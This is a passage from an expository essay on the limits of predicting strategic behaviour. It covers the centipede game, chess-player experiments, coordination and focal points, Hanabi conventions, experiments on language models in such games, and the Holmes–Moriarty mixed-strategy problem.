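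Aumann's theorem rules this out because it keeps Ben's opinion of what Ana would do at move 3 fixed, even after she has done something he was certain she would not do. Stalnaker lets Ben change his mind. Halpern's model covers both cases by adding a rule that selects, for any move that will not happen, the most similar situation in which it does. The choice of rule determines whether the model gives Aumann's result or Stalnaker's.

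Even a forecaster who is certain that both players are rational may therefore not know what they will do. What they do can depend on how Ben would interpret a mistake by Ana, and the forecaster can't learn this by watching them play unless she makes one.

### Small doubts and long cooperation

In 1982, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson dropped the assumption that players are certain about each other. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other follows tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A selfish player then has a reason to cooperate, because defecting early would reveal their selfishness and end the cooperation. Kreps and his colleagues showed that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the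 probability of tit for tat but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game both players cooperate in most rounds.

The same thing happens in the centipede game. Suppose Ana and Ben are both selfish, but Ben thinks there is a 5% chance that Ana is someone who always continues, and Ana knows he thinks so.

If a selfish Ana always stopped at move 1, continuing would convince Ben that she was cooperative. He would then continue too, so a selfish Ana would want to continue. But if a selfish Ana always continued, Ben would learn nothing from her move, and he would stop. In equilibrium, a selfish Ana continues just often enough to leave Ben indifferent between stopping and continuing, which he is when he thinks there is a one-in-seven chance that she will continue again. Since the 5% chance that Ana is cooperative is a seventh of 35%, Ben must expect someone in Ana's position to continue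 35% of the time at move 1.

In longer games, a smaller doubt is enough. If the payoffs keep doubling, each extra pair of moves makes the necessary doubt seven times smaller. The table shows how likely Ben should think it is that Ana will continue at move 1:

| Chance that Ana always continues | Four moves | Six moves | Ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 100% |
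| 1% | 7% | 49% | 100% |
| 5% | 35% | 100% | 100% |

If the game has ten moves and Ben has a 1% doubt that Ana is selfish, both players are certain to continue for the first four moves. A forecaster who knew that both were selfish, but didn't know about Ben's doubt, would wrongly predict that the game would stop immediately.

The kind of doubt matters as well as its size. Here Ben suspects that Ana may be cooperative, which makes it worthwhile to continue. In the three-move game, he suspected that she was careless, so he stopped, even though both would have gained by continuing.

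### Chess players in the centipede game

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published the first well-known centipede experiment in 1992. Students played four-move and six-move versions for money. McKelvey and Palfrey chose the game because they expected equilibrium predictions to do badly in it. The first player ended the game on the first move in only 37 of 662 games. McKelvey and Palfrey tried to explain this with a model like the one above, in which players think a few opponents may be altruists.

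In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) got a very different result with highly ranked chess players, who are used to thinking ahead. When the players knew they were facing other chess players, 69% of those who moved first stopped at once, including all 26 grandmasters.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij also ran a laboratory experiment in which each person played ten games. Students stopped immediately about ten times as often against chess players as against other students. Chess players stopped immediately less often against students than against each other. Playing against chess players would not have made the students much better at reasoning, so the change probably came from what they expected their opponents to do.

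Levitt and colleagues then repeated the field experiment with 206 players at two American chess tournaments in 2008. They put the two players in each pair in separate rooms and passed their decisions between the rooms by instant message. The game had six moves, and the payoffs continued to double, so that Ana's position would pay $256 and Ben's $64 if nobody stopped. The table compares their results with the equilibrium for a 5% chance that the first player always continues:

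| Move | Pairs that reached it | Stopped there | Predicted with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 98 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 88 | 19% | 65% |
| 4 | 71 | 35% | 86% |
| 5 | 46 | 59% | 86% |
| 6 | 19 | 63% | 100% |

None of the 16 grandmasters who moved first stopped at once. The model in which players have a small doubt about their opponents correctly predicts that most will continue at first and stop more often later, but these players continued far more often than it predicts from move 3 onwards. Seven of the 19 who reached the last move continued even there, giving up $64 each. Selfish players who understood the game would not do this, so players had reason to suspect that some opponents were generous.

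Continuing was also more profitable on average at every move except the last. First players who continued at move 1 received $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they would have got by stopping. A selfish player who predicted these opponents well would therefore have ignored the backward induction prediction.

Levitt and colleagues tested whether the players could reason backwards at all by having the same pairs play two versions of Race to 100. In one, players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. This strategy works whatever the opponent does, so the players don't need to guess whether the opponent is rational or generous.

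In 57% of these games, one player took control at 10 and kept it to the end. When players could add up to 10, the winning totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. The first player found this solution at once in only 13% of those games. Even chess players found backward induction much harder when the pattern was less obvious.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version of Race to 100. In the centipede game, they had ten chances between them to stop at move 1 and took none. Over the whole game, they stopped on about 16% of their turns, compared with 15% for the players who did worst at Race to 100. Their ability to reason backwards did not bring their play in the centipede game any closer to the backward induction prediction.

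### Why the two chess experiments disagree

Levitt and colleagues followed the earlier field experiment as closely as they could, so the difference in results is hard to explain. Skill can't explain it, because the grandmasters all stopped in one experiment and all continued in the other. Practice at Race to 100 can't explain it either, because only 2% of the pairs who played the centipede game before either race stopped at move 1.

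Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating. Some agree on draws before a game or arrange to split the prize money. One grandmaster in their experiment said he continued because his opponent was a friend he could trust, although he didn't know who the opponent was. But this habit doesn't explain why the players in the earlier experiment were less trusting, unless customs differed between the two groups.

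The players may also have had different expectations. In the earlier experiment they knew that their opponents were chess players, while in the later one they probably only guessed it. With these payoffs, a selfish first player should stop only if he expects fewer than one opponent in seven to continue. In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, 90% of the second players who got a turn continued. If the first players in the earlier experiment expected nearly everyone to stop, stopping was just as reasonable. Neither experiment measured these expectations, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a forecaster would have to know what chess players at a particular event believed about one another, and their ratings would be little help.

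### Language models and known endings

To test whether language models use backward induction, researchers have to tell them when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that compared models' cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, about 90% of rounds, with the backward induction prediction of constant defection. The models had not been told which round was the last, so they had no last move to reason back from.

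Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, did tell 25 models how many rounds they would play. The table shows how often four of them cooperated in ten-round games:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

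GPT-5 Nano, a small model, came closest to the backward induction prediction, but playing this way could earn fewer points against some opponents, which included simple programs such as tit for tat. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects against tit for tat earns 14 points over ten rounds, while one who cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 32. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden change in round 10 would suit a selfish player who expects opponents to return cooperation.

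Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in the last round 57% of the time. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have applied backward induction. The figures also combine ten games, and in at least two of them universal defection is not the equilibrium. The first three models in the table played each game only once against each opponent. The sudden drops are too large to dismiss for these reasons, but Opus's 57% is harder to interpret.

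Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested eight models on two six-move centipede games without letting them reason before answering. At most of the moves, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B almost always stopped, as backward induction predicts. But GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed a test of the rules less than 23% of the time. These two may have stopped without reasoning about the later moves, in which case a forecaster who assumed they were rational would have been right by luck.

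Most of the models behaved more consistently than people do, but they differed from one another. In the version that ended with an equal split if nobody stopped, GPT-5.1 always continued. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always stopped from the third move onwards. A forecaster who had watched GPT-5.1 could have predicted its next game almost perfectly, but would have been wrong about GPT-5.4.

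## Choosing among several equilibria

In the centipede game, careful reasoning at least points to one answer, even if few people act on it. In many other games, the players can find every equilibrium and still not know what to do. The standard example goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote in 1755 about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide, without talking, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. A stag is worth 4 to each of them, but it takes both of them to catch it. Either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3:

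| | Ben hunts the stag | Ben hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana hunts the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana hunts a hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to a hare would get 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to the stag would get nothing. In a third equilibrium, each hunts the stag with probability 3/4. If Ben hunts the stag with probability p, Ana can expect 4p from the stag and 3 from a hare, so she is indifferent when p is 3/4, and the same is true for Ben. In this equilibrium they catch the stag only 56% of the time and average 3 each, no more than they would get from hares.

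In 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of which equilibrium rational players should choose. One of their criteria, payoff dominance, favours an equilibrium that gives every player more than the others do, which here is hunting the stag. Another, risk dominance, favours the equilibrium that players would lose more by leaving. In a game like this one, we multiply the two players' losses from switching alone. The result is 1 × 1 = 1 for the stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hares, so risk dominance favours hares. Ana should also choose hares if she thinks Ben is equally likely to do either, because the stag is then worth 2 to her on average and a hare is worth 3.

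The two criteria select different equilibria whenever a hare is worth between 2 and 4. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so their theory selects the stag equilibrium even if a hare is worth 3.99. At that value, Ana should hunt the stag only if she is more than 99.7% sure that Ben will too.

### Why skill at finding equilibria is not enough

Ana's best choice depends on what Ben will do, which depends on what he expects her to do. Both options are rationalizable, so common knowledge of rationality doesn't exclude either.

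Game theorists have proposed many stricter definitions of equilibrium, hoping to rule out all but one equilibrium in each game. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, points out that most of these definitions only test whether players would want to follow an equilibrium that everybody already expects. Hunting the stag and hunting hares both pass that test. A more capable player might find the equilibria faster, but would still be unsure how the others will choose among them, which Crawford calls strategic uncertainty.

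Repeating a game usually adds equilibria. The folk theorem applies to games repeated with no known last round. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future, almost any average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to.

When the two bakers knew they had exactly ten days, backward induction led both to charge £3 a loaf throughout rather than £4. Suppose instead that after each day there is a 90% chance of another. Both charging £3 every day is still an equilibrium, and earns each of them £60 a day. In another, both charge £4 until one undercuts the other and £3 from then on, which earns them £90 each. In a third, Ana undercuts Ben every third day, and both charge £3 from then on if either departs from this pattern. She then averages about £93 a day and he averages £70. A forecaster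 who knew only that both bakers were perfectly rational could not tell which of these patterns, or countless others, they would follow.

### When one person can spoil the result

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a stag hunt with more players and more options. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7. In every round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort:

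| | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Student chooses 7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **Student chooses 4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **Student chooses 1** | – | – | $0.70 |

The game has an equilibrium at each of the seven effort levels, and everyone is best off when all choose 7. According to Crawford, the students' choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% were choosing 1. They seem to have understood the game, because when the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately. When effort became costly again, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

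The size of the group helps to explain this. Suppose a student considers only efforts of 7 and 1, and expects the others to do the same. Choosing 7 is worthwhile if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others choose 7. A single partner therefore has to be at least 50% likely to choose 7, while each of 14 others deciding independently has to be about 95% likely to. When some of the same students later played in fixed pairs, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds.

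Neither of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria predicts all of this. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri's *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (2008) compared several models of first-round choices in these and related experiments. Payoff dominance with some random error fitted better than risk dominance, and usually better than level-k models. But in the large groups, payoff dominance predicted the later rounds poorly, because most students had moved to the risk-dominant effort of 1 by then.

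A year later, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, made pay depend on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Crawford reports that, with minor exceptions, groups of nine settled on their first-round median within ten rounds. A forecaster could therefore predict where a group would settle after watching its first round, but not from the rules alone.

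### Labels that do not affect payoffs

Players who have no shared history may still coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out so that each expects the other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people who can't talk to each other often do this. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would win 1% of the time. People do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100.

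*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* notes that changing the labels on the options does not change the game as standard theory describes it. A forecaster who knows only the payoffs therefore lacks the information that the players use.

Crawford compares two traffic problems. Two drivers who meet head-on are safe if both keep left or both keep right. At a junction, one has to go and the other has to stop. In standard theory these are the same game with different labels. But every driver can follow the rule "keep left", whereas drivers at a junction would crash if they all followed the rule "go". A traffic light solves the problem by showing the two drivers different colours, so that both can follow the rule "go on green".

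In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) compared students who could give any answer they liked with students who were trying to match an unknown partner's answer. Asked to name a day of the year, 6% of those answering freely chose Christmas Day, compared with 44% of those trying to match.

### Why it might be rational to follow a focal point

Choosing Christmas Day makes sense if your partner will choose it too, but your partner's choice depends on yours in the same way. The economist Michael Bacharach thought that players' choices depend on how they describe their options to themselves. Suppose two people win if they pull the same one of ten levers, nine white and one red. A player who doesn't notice the colours can only pull a lever at random, while one who does can choose the red lever or pull a white one at random. If both choose red, they are certain to match, but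 if both choose white, they match only one time in nine. Noticing the colours turns a choice among ten equal levers into a game with one clearly better equilibrium. This doesn't explain why a rational player should expect the other to aim for it.

The economist Robert Sugden has defended an answer called team reasoning. Each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what you will do?", and then does their part. In Ann and Bob's game, where matching on C earned them 3 each and matching on D earned them 1 each, Ann can then choose C without first predicting what Bob will do.

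Level-k models explain focal points without this change of question. In these models, a level-0 player picks whatever appeals to them, and players at each higher level try to match the choices of players one level below.

These accounts can lead to different predictions. Suppose the options are Paris, Rome and an industrial estate in Slough, and that when people are asked for their favourite, half say Paris and half say Rome. A level-1 player will choose Paris or Rome. Players who reason as a team may both choose Slough, because it is the odd one out and nothing obvious distinguishes the other two.

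Nicholas Bardsley and others tested the two accounts in 2010 with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked some to pick an answer, some to guess what another person had picked, and some to try to give the same answer as another person. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues reanalysed the answers in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026). In Amsterdam, people tended to choose extreme options when picking or guessing, but they used a different principle when coordinating and matched more often, which fits team reasoning. Bardsley and his colleagues thought the Nottingham results fitted level-k thinking better, so a forecaster can't assume that people always reason in the same way.

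### When the players disagree slightly

Focal points can fail when players want different outcomes, even if the difference is tiny. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to imagine choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and the less famous AT&T Building. They and a student they couldn't talk to would both win money if they chose the same one. When both buildings paid each player $100, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two random players would match 82% of the time. When each building paid a different player an extra dollar, the expected match rate fell to about 50%.

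In another game, the only labels were X and Y. With equal payments of $5, players would match 64% of the time. With payments of $5 and $5.10, they would match only 38% of the time, which is worse than tossing coins. Most players had chosen the option that paid their partner the extra ten cents.

A level-k model can explain this. Suppose that 53% of the time, level-0 players choose the option that pays them more, and that Ana is a level-1 player. She expects 0.53 × $5 = $2.65 from choosing the option that pays Ben more, and 0.47 × $5.10 = $2.40 from choosing the one that pays her more. She therefore chooses the option that pays Ben more. If Ben reasons the same way, he chooses the option that pays Ana more, and they fail to coordinate. If the larger payment is $6, Ana expects 0.47 × $6 = $2.82 from the option that pays her more, so each chooses their own better-paid option and they fail again.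 In the experiment, most people did choose their own better-paid option when the difference was a dollar or more.

Players who reasoned as a team would have ignored the ten cents and used the label. Team reasoning therefore seems to predict behavior poorly once players have even a small conflict of interest.

### Conventions in Hanabi

Programs that learn by playing against copies of themselves can coordinate very well with those copies but badly with anyone else. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a card game in which players work together to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards but their own, so they rely on hints about colours and numbers. Two players can score more by giving a hint an extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) suggests, for example, that "blue" could mean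 "play your leftmost card", but "red" would work just as well.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 networks separately with the same method to play the cooperative card game Hanabi. The networks averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with one another, because they had learned different equilibria. In one case, a network used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner would have responded by playing its second card.

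Hu and colleagues' solution, Other-Play, gives each partner a different random relabelling of the colours during training. A secret meaning for "blue" then stops working, so the programs have to find strategies that don't depend on it. With an extra training task, this raised the average score when separately trained networks played together to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an Other-Play program, averaging 15.75, compared with 9.15 with a program trained by ordinary self-play.

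Other-Play did not remove every private convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play programs scored 23.98 with their own copies but 17.36 with separately trained programs. Off-belief learning, the newer method, first trains a program to interpret past moves without assuming any convention behind them, and it left a much smaller gap between the two scores.

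Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, compared several training methods with language models that write a program to play the game. They also paired the programs with Will-Hanabi, a program that follows conventions used by human players. The table shows some of the two-player scores:

| Program | With its own copy | With a separately made copy | With Will-Hanabi |
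|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more randomness in training | 24.5 | 24.4 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 5.2 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 14.9 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1, given the human conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

Extra randomness in training made separate copies almost perfectly compatible with each other, but they still scored under 5 with Will-Hanabi. The programs Fable wrote scored lower with one another but much higher with Will-Hanabi, even when Chirra and colleagues did not supply the conventions. Fable's training data probably included them, since the models in the study could recall most of these conventions when asked.

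Chirra and colleagues also varied the goal, using a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. When they asked models for programs that scored well with copies of themselves, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher but lost more points when paired with separately made ones. When they asked for programs that worked with unfamiliar partners, more capable models did better at that too. More capable models were therefore better both at exploiting private conventions and at avoiding dependence on them, so a forecaster would need to know which task the model had.

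### Language models that cannot talk to each other

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests slightly older models on a simpler problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light as a signal without losing any points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. If they have not agreed what the light means, Bob's guess scores zero on average, so removing the wall is better.

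Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro took it to mean a cat, although it wrote that the choice was arbitrary. GPT-5.2 called the opposite meaning "natural". The much smaller Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. It then switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information.

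Some models tried alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog". But in German, "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat), so this rule can fail if the two players read the game in different languages. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions worked better, and the models given it consistently removed the wall.

Labels can also conflict with payoffs. In another game, the models had to pull the same lever, and could choose one that paid slightly more or one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one that paid more. Either choice would have worked if both models had made it.

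Aharon and colleagues put the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models. Their main comparison used open-weight models. When told simply to pick an answer, these models agreed with one another more than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose central options, while people also used other clues, including cultural ones.

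More reasoning did not help. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer justification and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor rule for coordinating because Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the lists. Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people worked much better, raising their agreement to the human level or above in both sets of questions.

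## Mixed strategies and the Holmes–Moriarty problem

In a coordination game, both players do better when they can predict each other, but a fugitive does worse when his pursuer can predict him. The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this in 1928 and again in 1935 with an episode from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes is leaving London by train for Dover, to cross to the Continent. As the train pulls out, he sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, on the platform. Moriarty can hire a faster special train and catch up, but Holmes's train stops once on the way, at Canterbury. Each man has to choose a station without knowing the other's choice, and if they choose the same one, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

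In the story, Holmes expects Moriarty to hurry to Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's special train go past. A cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped at Canterbury, and a cleverer Holmes would have foreseen that and stayed on to Dover. This reasoning has no last step, because each man, like a level-k player, needs to think exactly one step further than the other.

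Many economists of the time assumed that people in an economy in equilibrium foresee the future perfectly. Morgenstern thought this was contradictory. He argued, in a passage quoted at length in Glasner's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), that the chain of guesses "can never be broken by an act of knowledge". Only an arbitrary decision could end it, and players with perfect foresight would foresee that decision too. He concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium were irreconcilable. Holmes and Moriarty can't both predict correctly, because Moriarty would then go where Holmes was going and Holmes would go where Moriarty wasn't.

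### The solution of 1944

The mathematician John von Neumann had published a way out in 1928, but Morgenstern didn't know about it. According to Sakai (2021), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*, somebody pointed him to the paper in 1935. The two men later met at Princeton, and they solved the train problem in their 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They gave Moriarty these payoffs:

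| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stops at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 for catching Holmes at either station. He loses 50 if Holmes escapes to the Continent, and gets 0 if they miss each other but Holmes stays in England. The game is zero-sum, so Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

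Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability q. His average payoff depends on what Holmes does:

Holmes goes to Dover: 100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50

Holmes gets off at Canterbury: 100(1 − q) = 100 − 100q

The two are equal when q is 0.6, and Moriarty then averages 40 whatever Holmes does. If he went to Dover more often than that, Holmes could hold him below 40 by getting off early. If he went less often, Holmes could do so by staying on the train. The same calculation for Holmes, which Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* works through, gives a 40% chance of going to Dover and a 60% chance of getting off at Canterbury. If both men follow these odds, there are four possible results:

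| Moriarty | Holmes | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dover | Canterbury | 36% | Holmes stays in England |
| Dover | Dover | 24% | Holmes dies |
| Canterbury | Canterbury | 24% | Holmes dies |
| Canterbury | Dover | 16% | Holmes reaches the Continent |

Holmes and Moriarty meet 48% of the time, so von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London. They noted that Doyle had each man take his more probable action, treating a 60% probability as a certainty. They found it somewhat misleading that Holmes wins completely in Doyle's version, since the odds favour Moriarty.

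Holmes might do slightly better with other odds. If both men tossed fair coins, Holmes would die 50% of the time, but he would escape to the Continent more often, and his average loss would be 37.5 instead of 40. But if Moriarty found out that Holmes was tossing a fair coin, he would go to Dover every time, and Holmes's average loss would rise to 50. If Holmes goes to Dover with a 40% chance, he never loses more than 40 on average, even if Moriarty knows the odds.

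A forecaster who knows the payoffs can therefore work out each man's odds and the average result over many chases. But the forecaster can't correctly predict either man's station more than 60% of the time, and each choice has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Whether Holmes survives a particular chase is slightly harder to predict, with an entropy of almost exactly one bit. Learning to play well doesn't make Holmes easier to predict. If he always got off at the first stop, his move would have zero entropy, and Moriarty would soon learn to wait for him there.

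### The minimax theorem

Without random choice, neither man can guarantee himself much. If Moriarty always goes to Dover, his worst payoff is 0, and if he always stops at Canterbury, it is −50, so the most he can guarantee is 0. Holmes risks losing 100 at either station. This leaves a gap between 0 and 100, and each man tries to gain part of it by guessing what the other will do.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that random choice closes this gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If x and y are the two players' mixed strategies, and E(x, y) is the first player's average payoff, then

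max over x of min over y of E(x, y) = min over y of max over x of E(x, y) = v

The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee if the opponent learns x and gives the best reply. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first if the first learns the second's strategy and gives the best reply. Both equal v, the value of the game, which is 40 in the train problem. Kjeldsen's *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* traces how von Neumann moved from his first proof in 1928 to a completely different one in the 1944 book.

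In an equilibrium, each player is indifferent among all the actions they sometimes take. If Holmes did better by going to Dover than by getting off at Canterbury, he would never get off at Canterbury. Each man's odds of choosing Dover or Canterbury make the two stops equally good for the other.

This can mislead a forecaster who thinks only about what a player wants. Suppose that reaching the Continent becomes three times as valuable to Holmes, and Moriarty's loss if Holmes gets there rises from 50 to 150. In equilibrium, Holmes then goes to Dover less often, 29% of the time instead of 40%, because Moriarty now guards Dover 71% of the time.

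Indifference also means that Holmes has no positive reason to use the equilibrium odds. If Moriarty uses his own equilibrium odds, Holmes loses 40 on average whether he goes to Dover, gets off at Canterbury or chooses between them at random with any odds. Like the shopper in front of identical tins of soup, he can only pick one without a reason. But he does have a reason not to let Moriarty learn that he favours one station.

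### What players do when they mix

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution suggests that players deliberately randomise. The Japanese game theorist Mitsuo Suzuki described Moriarty drawing from five lottery tickets, three marked "Dover" and two marked "Canterbury". Sakai finds it hard to imagine a man in desperate pursuit stopping to draw lots, and thinks the idea suits repeated games better than a single fight to the death. The objection has some force as psychology, but if Holmes knows how Moriarty thinks, Moriarty needs protection from being out-guessed even in a single chase.

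In 1973, the economist John Harsanyi showed that players can produce the same odds without any lottery, a result economists call purification. He assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only that player knows, such as whether Holmes feels like sea air that day. Suppose each man gets a private bonus for going to Dover, with every value from −5 to 5 equally likely. In equilibrium, Holmes goes to Dover whenever his bonus is above about 1, which happens 40.4% of the time. Moriarty goes whenever his is above about −1, which happens 60.4% of the time. As the bonuses shrink towards zero, these figures approach 40% and 60%. Each man nearly always has one best action and takes it, but to the other he seems to choose at random.

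Other theorists treat Holmes's mixed strategy as a description of what Moriarty believes. Holmes makes a definite choice, and the 40% measures Moriarty's uncertainty about it. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem fits this view, because in a two-player game the players' conjectures about each other's choices form the equilibrium.

The difference matters to a forecaster who isn't playing. If Holmes draws lots, nothing about him will reveal his choice before the draw. If Harsanyi's account is right, the odds reflect only what Moriarty can't see. Watson might then predict Holmes's station almost perfectly by noticing his mood, just as a colleague with traffic news could predict the experienced courier's route.

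### Whether this answers Morgenstern

A random draw is the kind of arbitrary decision that Morgenstern thought could end the chain of guesses, but nobody can foresee its result. Each man can know the other's odds, and know that the other knows his, without wanting to change his own. So equilibrium is compatible with perfect foresight of the odds, though not of the moves. Morgenstern was right that two opponents can't both foresee each other's moves, but wrong to conclude that equilibrium requires them to.

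Glasner gives another answer, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1937, Hayek argued that equilibrium means a state in which people's plans fit together because their expectations are right, so correct foresight is part of the definition of equilibrium rather than a cause of it. On this view, the train problem shows only that some situations have no equilibrium. Glasner accepts that mixed strategies provide one if Holmes and Moriarty play repeatedly. If they meet only once and can't randomise, there is no equilibrium, so neither can have correct foresight.

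Economists later restated the worry in terms of computability. Suppose each man hands his decision to a program that can read the other's program. To predict Moriarty's program, Holmes's might run a copy of it. But that copy would run a copy of Holmes's program, which would run another copy of Moriarty's, and so on forever, however fast the computers. A program that uses random numbers can avoid this if it has the payoffs, which are all it needs to calculate its odds. Players who try to learn each other's odds from experience, though, may fail.

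### Tennis serves

A tennis server has to choose a side before knowing which side the receiver expects. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, use made-up figures like these for the server's chance of winning the point:

| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve to the left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve to the right** | 73% | 49% |

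If the receiver expects a serve to the left two-thirds of the time, the server wins 65% of points on either side. Researchers can count how often servers win on each side, although they can't see what receivers expect and the real percentages vary with the players. If both players are in equilibrium, the two win rates should be equal, and the direction of each serve should be independent of the one before.

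Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, tested this with videotapes of ten matches between top male players. They analysed each server separately from each side of the court, which gave them 40 comparisons of the win rates for serves to the left and to the right. The rates differed significantly in only one, when Pete Sampras won 61% of points serving left and 85% serving right from one side of the court at the 1995 US Open. Chance alone would produce about two such differences in 40 comparisons. But the players switched between left and right more often than they would have if they had chosen randomly, a habit psychologists also find in people who are trying to behave randomly.

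Ten matches are too few to detect small departures from equilibrium. Gauriot and colleagues used ball-tracking data on nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates were still strikingly close to equal, but women's were less so. The women's results fitted the theory when the receiver ranked in the top half of the women in the data, but clearly did not when she ranked in the bottom half. The receiver's rank matters because her choices determine whether the server's win rates are equal.

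Both men and women switched direction too often. The average correlation between the direction of one serve and the next was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. For players who serve equally often to each side, this means switching about 54% of the time for men and 57.5% for women, instead of 50%. A regression in the same study implies larger effects, with men switching 58% of the time after a serve to the right and women 66%. Higher-ranked men had less of this bias, so their next serve was harder to predict from their last, but ranking made no difference among women.

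Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reach a less flattering conclusion about the very best players. They reject equal win rates for most of the leading men, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, even after including serves aimed at the receiver's body and letting the chance of success depend on the score and on where the last two serves went. They allow for previous serves because a server may be more accurate when repeating a serve, for example, or a receiver may be readier for it, so some switching could be part of good play.

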